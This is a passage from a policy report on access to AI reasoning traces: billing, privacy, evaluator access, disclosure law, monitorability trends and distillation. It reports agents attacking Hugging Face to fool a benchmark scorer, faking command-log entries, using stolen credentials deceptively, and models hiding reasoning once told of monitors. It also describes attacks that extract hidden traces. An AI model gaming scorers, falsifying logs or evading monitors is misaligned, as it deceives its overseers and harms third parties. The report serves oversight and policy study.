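Anthropic noted that its questions were easy enough for the models to answer without a reasoning trace, so traces may be more complete on harder tasks.

A developer can still use an incomplete trace. If the developer reads in it that the family parks on the street, they have found a misreading, whatever else the trace omits. But a trace with no visible mistake doesn't prove that the model reasoned well. A summary is weaker evidence still, because the summarizer can't restore a hint that was missing from the trace and may drop one that was there.

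### Paying for text you can't read

Customers of a closed model have to trust the provider's count of the reasoning tokens they are billed for. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) cites a single run in which OpenAI's o3 used 111 million tokens on a reasoning benchmark, at a cost of $66,772. Hidden reasoning made up more than 60 percent of that cost, or about $40,000, so overstating the reasoning tokens by 30 percent would have added about $12,000 to the bill. This example shows what a dishonest provider could do and is not evidence that OpenAI did it.

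The raw text would let a customer count the tokens and see what they were for, but it would not rule out padding. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) points out that a provider could instruct the model to think in as many steps as possible. The customer would then see the real trace and an accurate token count but still pay more than necessary.

Researchers have also proposed audits that keep the trace secret. In *CoIn* (2025), a trusted third party checks numerical fingerprints of the hidden tokens to verify how many there are and whether they are relevant to the task. The audit detected inflated counts up to 94.7 percent of the time. *Token Inflation* (2026) showed that a provider could evade this audit by reusing or inventing plausible blocks of reasoning, inflating the count by 1,469 percent on average. The audit is vulnerable because the auditor depends on evidence from the company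 under audit.

Publishing raw traces would therefore help less with billing than the complaints suggest. Customers can already compare what different models charge to complete the same task, whether or not the token counts are accurate. A readable trace would still help developers cut waste, for example by showing that a vague prompt leads the model to try the same wrong approach ten times.

### Records and personal data

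When an agent does damage, its owner may have to explain why. *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* (patrick, 2026) describes a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, who looked for the model's reasoning in the session logs on his own computer and found only an encrypted copy he could not read. He advises people to know this before they promise anyone an audit trail.

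The owner of an agent can still log what it received, what it answered and which commands it ran. These logs would show that the agent deleted a database, but they may not show whether it misread its instructions, mistook the database for a copy or followed an instruction hidden in a file. The owner would fix each of these problems differently. Saved summaries would help if they included the cause. The raw trace would be better evidence, although Anthropic's experiments with hints are a reason not to assume it is complete or accurate. The case for keeping traces as records rests mostly on this kind of argument, and one blogger's search of his own logs adds little evidence for it.

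Readable records also carry a privacy risk. *Soei* (2026) examined five months of one developer's agent logs and found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of 45 sessions. People had typed only 44 of the 1,326 affected records. The rest were messages the agents wrote or inputs they passed to their tools, because the agents kept repeating what they had seen. Because software could read the logs, the researchers could filter out these strings before permanent storage, and the stored version contained no matches.

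*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning traces frequently contain sensitive user data. Longer reasoning made models more careful about private details in their answers, but also led them to repeat more of those details in the traces. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) likewise found that models repeated more personal data from the prompt when they reasoned step by step, even when instructed not to. Encrypted reasoning probably contains plenty of the same material, but only the provider can check it.

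A cryptographer's blog post, *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), argues that an encrypted block can carry that data into a customer's files. Some customers receive these blocks because they don't want the provider to store their data, and they then store a version of it that they can't read.

Suppose a car owner asks the insurer from the earlier example to delete her address. The insurer can search its saved conversations and remove the address from her messages and the model's answers. It can't search the encrypted blocks, so it has to delete them whole, and the model can no longer continue from the reasoning in them. Schneier quotes the researchers' finding that developers often share session logs publicly without knowing what the encrypted blocks contain, so many don't realize there is anything to delete. A summary is unlikely to alert them, because a good summary would leave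 the address out.

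## What do outside overseers need to see?

Outside evaluators and investigators have more use for raw traces than most customers, because they need to work out why a model did something and whether its developer's account is right. A few groups have read raw traces from closed models, under agreements that usually let the companies redact the findings. The EU's code of practice gives some evaluators a claim to see traces, but the main American state laws do not. Newer models write down less of what monitors look for, so traces may become less useful, though they still reveal a good deal on long tasks.

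### What a trace adds to a record of actions

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them a cybersecurity benchmark with an automated scorer, and some of the tasks were impossible. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions.

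OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Many of the agents were already confident that their own task had no solution.

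The remedy depends on what the agents were trying to do. If they were trying to get the answers, OpenAI could protect the answers better. If they were trying to fool the scorer, OpenAI would also need to remove impossible tasks and ask whether training had taught its models to get a passing score by any means.

An overseer could have learned part of this explanation from the agents' messages, without the traces. The traces also showed that individual agents recognized the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought the group's research would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. An overseer with only a log of commands could not distinguish an agent that recognized these problems from one that had misunderstood its instructions.

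The traces also helped the investigators check the log. Some agents had found a way to make the log show a different command from the one they ran, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them small tests. The agents discussed this tampering openly in their traces and showed little interest in altering the traces. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that the agents may not have cared who read their traces because OpenAI had tried to avoid training on them. METR could not rule out subtler tampering.

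The investigation didn't test what readers would miss if they saw only summaries. But the transcripts were so long that the team used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of them and write up notable events. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. These write-ups were not the reasoning summaries that customers receive, but a summarizer could also make misconduct in a trace sound more innocent than it was.

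A summary can also hide strange wording. Apollo Research, a British organization that tests models for deception, read raw traces from OpenAI's o3 in a joint 2025 study with the company. Some passages used ordinary words such as "watchers" and "disclaim" in ways that were hard to interpret. A plain-English summary would have made the reasoning look clearer than it was, and an evaluator would not have known that part of the record was becoming unreadable.

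Even the raw text has gaps, as research on faithfulness suggests it would. When AISI tested models for cheating, every model attempted it, and the traces often contained no reasoning about it. Asking the models about it did not reliably reveal it either.

A court would probably use reasoning traces to establish what a company knew. If an agent had written about forbidden actions for weeks before it caused damage, and the company's monitors had flagged the text, a claimant could argue that the company had been warned. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue that AI systems that nobody can monitor undermine accountability.

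Courts can obtain records that a company would never publish, and can restrict who reads them. In the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, for example, a judge ordered the company to give the other side 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations. A similar order for reasoning traces would work only if the company had kept them.

### How OpenAI tested monitorability

The Hugging Face case is a single incident. For a broader comparison of traces with actions, the best source is a set of 13 evaluations, covering 24 test environments, that OpenAI published in December 2025. They measure how well one model, the monitor, can predict something about another model's behavior. The evaluations are of three types:

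- In an intervention test, the researchers change something, such as adding a hint to a question, and ask whether the monitor can tell why the model's behavior changed.
- In a process test, experts list the few ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took.
- In an outcome test, the researchers can measure a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and the monitor has to predict it.

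*Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind the evaluations, scores each monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90 percent of cheating and clears 80 percent of honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest work.

In almost every setting, monitors that read traces did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Longer traces made models easier to monitor. Giving the monitor more time to think helped more when it could read the trace, which suggests that traces would be useful to an overseer with a large budget. But the results varied by behavior, and models were very hard to monitor on one test of sycophancy, in which a model changes its behavior to please the user.

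OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy". This improved monitoring, but less so when the monitor could read only the model's reply and not the new reasoning trace, which revealed more than the reply. OpenAI called these results preliminary, but they suggest that an evaluator who can interview a model but can't read its traces is at a disadvantage.

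Hidden traces also limited the evaluations. OpenAI compared its own models with outside models that gave access to their full traces: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking and a small model from DeepSeek. The comparison included no recent closed model from another company, so it could not show whether one leading developer's models were easier to monitor than another's.

In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets and the code for computing the score (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). Anyone can now run these tests on an open-weight model, but an outsider still needs the developer to supply the raw traces to run them properly on a closed one.

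### Are traces becoming less informative?

OpenAI's December 2025 results were fairly reassuring about the future. Monitorability did not materially decline during two of its large reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards, and it rose in the early steps. But at the same level of ability, a larger model that reasoned briefly was harder to monitor than a smaller one that reasoned at length. OpenAI suggested that companies might have to use the smaller model and accept the extra computing it needs, which it called a "monitorability tax".

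AISI was more pessimistic in May 2026. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities, and concludes that present oversight depends on properties of AI systems that are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. Introducing the report, Taylor (2026) ranks reasoning traces as the most informative signal monitors now have. Watching actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight, because it works when a harmful action is obvious, but it isn't sufficient.

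AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. The most drastic for traces is latent reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in its internal state and leaves no readable trace to show or hide. According to the report, experts disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant, and about whether monitoring a model's actions, with safeguards that block or reverse suspicious ones, could prevent harm if there were no traces.

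By late 2026 some of the predicted decline had appeared in tests. OpenAI's follow-up study in November looked at two abilities that could make a trace less useful: a model may solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning, or it may control what it writes well enough to leave out the part that matters. Pachocki and his colleagues found that better base-model training and some architecture changes improve the first ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can improve the second.

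They call the two abilities imperfect proxies but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces. The finding about control partly reverses OpenAI's earlier finding that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their traces and got worse at it with more training after the initial stage.

AISI measured the same two abilities when it tested models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The AISI figures in the table come from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The last row draws on The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, which quotes the model's system card.

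| Property | Earlier models | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest mathematics solved without written working (AISI) | Problems that take a strong competition student about 6 minutes | Problems that take about 40 minutes, for GPT-6 Astra |
| Leaving specified content out of a trace when told to (AISI) | Less able to do it | More able, but still struggle in traces of tens of thousands of words |
| Monitorability in OpenAI's own tests | Most leading models "fairly monitorable" in December 2025 | A "substantial decrease" for GPT-6 Astra |

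The 40-minute figure is an estimate of difficulty, not the time the model took. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate estimate that uses a broader set of tasks, puts the figure between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The same researchers had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028, so even the low end of their new range is ahead of that forecast.

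Models also seem to detect that someone is reading. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its trace that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning once they were told about a monitor. These results support Anthropic's speculative worry in 2025 that a model might hide some of its thoughts if it knew they would be read. However, telling a model about a monitor is different from publishing its traces, and nobody has shown that publication alone has this effect.

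The evidence has other limits. AISI told models to omit content, and its report contains no data on how often they do so unprompted in real use. Solving a mathematics problem without written working doesn't show that a model could plan a long deception that way. Agents that tried to tamper with their own records still reasoned about it openly, according to 凤凰网科技, and METR found no evidence that any had successfully altered their reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehavior is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

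But overseers would find it hard to rely on a model's actions instead. In a simulated test where the monitor could not read traces, recent models escaped detection more often than earlier ones. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI will probably be unable to rely on traces as it does now within a year, and that it has no promising replacement ready. This is a critic's forecast, but OpenAI's own studies point the same way.

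If traces come to reveal less about a model's plans but still contain hazardous facts, the case for showing them to everyone gets weaker. The case for showing them to evaluators doesn't weaken as quickly, because someone has to read the raw traces to find out how much they still reveal. Summaries would be a poor way to check this, since a fluent summary of an uninformative trace may look much like a summary of an informative one. Traces will probably stay informative longest on long, difficult tasks, which are also most likely to interest an investigator.

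### Who has read raw traces, and on what terms?

METR has published the most about the terms of its access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw traces, and shared information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down.

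Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit reports for a company's approval. In this pilot, the companies had no right to approve the public report, but each could redact its own non-public information. A company could also drop out without the public learning that it had taken part, as long as it had not yet approved any of that information for release.

METR says it needs good relations with the companies, so it set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR stands by its conclusions, and it got further than outsiders had before, but readers can't tell from the report which claims it left out.

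OpenAI set narrower terms for the Hugging Face investigation. It chose the dates and agreed seven questions with the investigators. The scope excluded similar behavior during training since May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. Their first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out its limitations, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. It told them the transcripts were unredacted.

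The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from raw traces. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 of these "for IP reasons", and METR replaced some of the others with labeled paraphrases. Readers could still follow the argument, but they had to trust that METR's paraphrases were accurate.

OpenAI cited intellectual property as its reason, even though the traces came from agents engaged in a real cyberattack. OpenAI may have removed hazardous details under its general right to redact, but the cap on quotations also applied to harmless passages, such as those showing an agent's excitement at finding other agents.

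AISI tests models from several developers before release. It has reported what models wrote about being tested, so it must have had some access to their reasoning text. Its December report identifies one model only by a code name and does not disclose the developer. In December 2025 Google DeepMind announced an agreement to share proprietary models and data with AISI, and the research topics include monitoring reasoning traces. AISI depends on such agreements, and it says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

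Apollo got access to o3 through joint research with OpenAI, which let it publish excerpts from the raw traces. These excerpts are an unusually detailed public record of a closed model's reasoning. But a research partner studies questions both sides have agreed on, while an investigator may want to pursue one the company would rather avoid.

These cases show that a company can let outsiders read raw traces without showing them to the public. Hazardous information is a weak reason to refuse such access, because a few vetted researchers are unlikely to use a trace to build a weapon. The risk is mainly that a trace leaks or that the researchers publish hazardous details.

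### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

METR's next large assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much the public may still not see. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, so the disputed material was mainly internal company data rather than reasoning traces. The disclosure question is the same, because outsiders had to rely on someone else's reading of evidence they could not see.

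Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's researchers spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, working the hours of roughly two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was so uncertain that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

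Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could speed up other developers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

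Anthropic's reason may be sincere, since publishing a document that explained how to speed up AI research could help less careful developers as well as rivals. But the same reason would justify hiding almost anything useful about how a leading company works, and outsiders can't judge whether a particular redaction was necessary.

The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about it. A second opinion would be most useful in such cases, since another expert might have weighed the evidence differently, but readers can't test METR's judgment without seeing that evidence.

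Still, the public learned something from the arrangement that Anthropic had not told them. Anthropic also showed METR the private version of its August 2026 risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models in mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator who read only the public version would have had less basis for disagreeing.

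The companies and METR had tried this on a smaller scale. For an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts and commented publicly on the redaction decisions. It warned that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the American law that comes closest to a rule on redaction. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

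SB 53 does not mention reasoning traces, and a company can comply without showing one to anybody. The company must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and these include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. A trace might be the best evidence of such deception, but the law doesn't require the company to submit it with the report.

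SB 53 lets companies redact the documents it requires them to publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Readers can therefore learn that a passage is missing and roughly why, and an authority with the legal power to demand the original can still obtain it.

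This rule would suit reasoning traces well, but it rarely applies to them. A company that cut a dangerous line from a trace quoted in its published risk assessment would have to explain the cut and keep a copy of what it removed, but it would have neither duty if it never published the trace. The rule also doesn't cover METR's assessment of Anthropic, because METR wrote it under a private agreement. That agreement gave METR the right to describe the redactions, and another evaluator might not get the same terms.

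New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, closely follows California's SB 53 after amendments the governor negotiated. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, who have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Like SB 53, it requires companies to publish information about their safety practices but does not give anyone a right to read reasoning traces.

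The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety chapter for developers of the most capable models. Developers that sign it agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their strongest released versions, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the models' "chains-of-thought", where available. A company can skip this if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.

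The code doesn't require companies to publish traces or show them to customers. Each company publishes its own criteria for choosing evaluators, and words such as "adequate" are open to interpretation. A company might try to offer summaries instead of traces, but a summary is not a chain of thought in the usual sense, and giving evaluators a summary would defeat the purpose of testing a version with few safeguards.

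The code is voluntary, though signing it is the simplest way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, but Meta refused. The Act lets the European Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't cooperate. The Commission could use these powers to obtain reasoning traces even from a company that hasn't signed the code.

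### Neutral inspectors

Some safety researchers have proposed that when companies consider information too sensitive to publish, a third party without conflicts of interest should inspect it and publish its conclusions. They suggested this for information about whether and how companies train on reasoning traces, where outsiders have mostly had to trust the companies' statements. For example, OpenAI assured METR that it had put no direct training pressure on GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning. Critics worried that a carefully worded assurance like this could be true and still leave out training with indirect effects. An inspector would need to see the training records, because repeating the company's assurance would add little.

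METR has a similar list for investigating incidents. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. In the Hugging Face case, it got nearly complete transcripts and spoke with nine researchers in some depth, so it could say a good deal about what the agents did and why. It could not run the main model, and its investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training.

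Inspection on this scale is expensive. Six days of work on the Hugging Face transcripts used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. A university group could not afford this without the company's help. The cost is much easier to justify after a serious incident, or before releasing a model far stronger than its predecessors, than for routine checks. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to rely on AI analysts. These analysts made errors, some of which went unnoticed for a while.

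Companies can also object that every additional reader is a security risk. An evaluator holding thousands of raw traces would be an attractive target for rivals and foreign intelligence services. An evaluator's own tests can also go wrong. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people. It paused its riskiest tests of this kind and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), resumed most of its work only after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. The incident did not involve leaked traces, but a company could reasonably ask for similar precautions before sharing its own. Evaluators can also read traces on the company's premises, as the Hugging Face team did, so that the company doesn't have to send copies elsewhere.

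Independence is harder to secure. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among its past partners, and all five have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. It also works with AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office. METR refuses payment for these assessments, but a company that disliked a report could decline to take part in the next one. The Hugging Face investigators wrote that they were aware of this and that it influenced their drafting and redaction, because they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in.

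One reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong copy of the investigators' report, blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and to control what they publish. If companies refused, the reader argued, the law should compel them to agree once an incident passed a set level of severity.

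A legal right of access would remove the threat that a company won't invite outside investigators back, which no private agreement can do. The law would also have to specify who may see the traces, how they must protect them and which redactions a company may insist on. For redactions, lawmakers could start with SB 53's duty to justify them and keep the originals, and extend it to traces and to reports by outside investigators.

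## Does hiding the reasoning keep it out of the wrong hands?

By November 2026, nearly every attempt to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's newest model failed in the company's own tests. That makes it much harder for a rival to collect enough traces to copy the model's abilities, which is the danger OpenAI now emphasizes. This protection does less to stop someone who wants one dangerous passage, because that person needs to succeed only once and can also download an open-weight model, some months behind the best closed ones, and read everything it writes, including its reasoning.

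### How one model learns from another's reasoning

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker model, the student, to reproduce the teacher's responses one token at a time. Given the prompt x and the response so far, the student assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training adjusts the student to give the teacher's tokens higher probabilities by reducing the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), where yₜ is the teacher's token at position t.

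A bare answer gives the student little to learn from. In the greatest common divisor example from Anthropic's guide, a student trained only on the answer, 21, isn't shown how to reach it. In the full working, dividing 1071 by 462 leaves 147, dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and dividing 147 by 21 leaves 0. Each step is easy to predict from the one before, so the student can learn a procedure that works on other numbers. A raw trace may also include the teacher's errors and corrections, which a summary would probably omit, though they could help the student recover from its own mistakes.

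DeepSeek did this with its own model in January 2025. It had R1 write about 800,000 worked solutions, kept the correct and readable ones, and trained six existing open-weight models on them without reinforcement learning, according to TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026). Zhou and colleagues later tested one of the six, R1-70b, for unsafe traces.

After training a student model on a teacher's reasoning, a developer can improve it further with reinforcement learning. *Adversarial Distillation* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) points out that the first stage helps the second. A student earns no reward for a hard problem it never solves, and learning from the teacher's reasoning first gives it more successes to learn from.

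### OpenAI's safety argument

OpenAI's November 2026 safety case depends on the claims that training on a model's exact reasoning traces passes on more ability than training on summaries does, and that the resulting copy may lack the original's safeguards.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the experiment behind the first claim. A teacher model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra worked on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained two student models from the same starting model, one on reasoning summaries of the kind customers see and the other on the full traces. It then trained both with light reinforcement learning and tested them on two cybersecurity benchmarks. In every row of the table except the last, the students had a budget of about 520,000 tokens, the largest in the experiment.

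| Benchmark and stage | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning, with about 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |

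With the largest budget, the student trained on exact traces did better every time, but the other student's final scores were still 73 percent as high on ExploitBench and 80 percent as high on SEC-bench Pro. On SEC-bench Pro, reinforcement learning narrowed the gap from 11.8 points to 7.8. Without the exact traces, a copier would have missed out on a meaningful part of the ability, but far from all of it. The comparison doesn't show how much either student learned from the teacher, because some of each score may come from the starting model or from the reinforcement learning.

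The last row shows the opposite, likely because the student trained on exact traces had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, note that training on long traces tends to make students wordy. They had two models shorten traces to 8.6 to 21 percent of their original length, which cut the training text to 12 to 30 percent. A copier who wants a cheap, quick student might therefore prefer something closer to a summary. Someone hunting for flaws in a large program can probably pay for the long token budget, so the rows that favor exact traces matter more for security.

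The teacher's tasks were defensive, but ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as the code inside browsers. OpenAI concluded that a large collection of exact traces, even from authorized work, can teach skills beyond that work. It tested only one starting model and one training procedure, and plans to try others.

The claim about safeguards rests on how distillation works. A collection of coding traces contains few refusals, so a model trained on it learns little about refusing. The classifiers that screen a closed model's requests and answers run on the company's servers, so a copier doesn't get them. Zhou and colleagues found that R1-70b behaved less safely than the Llama model DeepSeek had started from, so training on R1's reasoning seems to have weakened safeguards the Llama model already had. But R1's own safeguards were weak, and a careful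 developer could add safety training to a copy afterwards.

The danger of copying a model through its reasoning depends on what the original can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's assessment that both GPT-6.2 models meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of its two danger levels, and its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A copy with three-quarters of that ability and no safeguards would be a serious problem, though a copy of a model from 2024 would not have been.

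### How well the protection holds

In 2026, researchers recovered hidden reasoning traces from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, including hazardous information that the models had left out of their refusals. Schneier reported that the researchers disclosed the weakness to the companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since announced stronger protections. In October, Mascellino (2026) reported in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* that Xint, a firm that looks for software vulnerabilities, had obtained raw traces from OpenAI's leading models through another weakness.

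Rivals also tried to extract the reasoning. OpenAI announced on September 30 that it had disrupted a campaign that began in early July. On July 24 and 25 alone, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests designed to extract reasoning. OpenAI did not say how many succeeded. It judged that people connected with Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, were at the center of the campaign. The operators did not break OpenAI's encryption or get direct access to stored conversations, so there is no sign that they could read what other customers had written.

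OpenAI's November figures come from tests in which six AI models acted as attackers. Each had access only to what an outside user would see, and changed its approach based on the target's responses. The table gives the average success rates.

| What the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original protections | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated protections |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
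| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The improvement is very large, but both the model and its protections changed between the two columns, so the test can't separate their effects. The test's main limit is that it covers only the attacks these six attackers came up with. Outsiders found the gaps earlier in the year, and a new kind of attack could succeed far more often than 0.9 percent of the time until somebody noticed it. The updated protections also have no effect on traces that people collected over the summer.

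OpenAI looks for coordinated campaigns as well as single requests. Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports that the company acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the pace increased significantly over the summer. This enforcement probably matters more for distillation than the success rate of any single attack, because copying a model takes a great many responses, and requests on that scale are hard to hide.

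Anthropic measures something closer to the real harm, the amount of data that distillers harvest. Early evidence suggests that its new methods have cut that amount by 90 to 99 percent. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A 90 percent cut would have left them with about 1.6 million exchanges, twice the number of solutions DeepSeek used to train its six students, but a 99 percent cut would have left only about 160,000.

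These protections also burden honest customers. With OpenAI's newer models, if a developer's software shortens or edits an earlier part of a conversation, the API discards the reasoning that came after it. The model then has to reason again, which costs more, takes longer and can make the answer worse. OpenAI offers its own tool for shortening conversations without this loss. 日本時事新聞 reports that Anthropic wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests but charges for the requests it blocks, and that OpenAI's report gives no comparable error rate.

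### Do copiers need the exact trace?

A rival might be able to copy most of a model's reasoning ability without seeing the hidden text. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers usually test protections too early. They measure the student model straight after distillation, but a real copier would then train it further with reinforcement learning. Some protections that looked effective after distillation failed after this further training. Using only data that is easy to get from current APIs, Javaheri and colleagues improved students' reasoning as much as attacks that recover the full hidden traces do.

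This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's experiment, in which exact traces kept their advantage after reinforcement learning. That reinforcement learning was light, and a longer run might have closed the gap. The skills tested also differed. Javaheri and colleagues measured reasoning, while OpenAI measured the ability to find and exploit software flaws, where the details of a long attempt may matter more. Running both methods on the same students and benchmarks would show which explanation is right. Until someone does, OpenAI's result is the better guide to cybersecurity, and Javaheri and colleagues' result is a good reason not to assume it holds for other skills.

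Their result also weakens the case for publishing altered traces. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) proposes changing a trace before release so that a student learns less from it, and criticizes earlier methods for making the teacher worse too. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a protection probably won't work if it leaks enough to reconstruct the reasoning approximately. They see more promise in protections that examine many requests together. A rewritten trace that is useful to a person may well leak that much, which casts doubt on the 2025 method that rewrote traces while keeping their information. That method had seemed a promising way to help readers while hindering copiers.

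Developers can use a strong model to improve a weaker one without seeing the stronger model's reasoning. They can train on its answers, have it clean up training data, or have it grade the weaker model's attempts. Anthropic's February report describes DeepSeek using Claude as a grader. Hiding the reasoning doesn't prevent these uses, so it can only be part of a defence against copying.

### One dangerous passage or a whole ability

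The two dangers in OpenAI's September report, leaked information and copied abilities, are separate, so a protection that works well against copying may do little to stop a leak.

If each attempt succeeds 0.9 percent of the time, as in OpenAI's test of reasoning from the current request, collecting 800,000 traces, as many as DeepSeek used, would take about 89 million attempts. Someone who wants a single passage would have an even chance of getting it within 77 attempts. At the earlier rate of 22.9 percent, they would probably have succeeded by the third attempt, so the new protections help here too, but software could still make 77 attempts in an afternoon.

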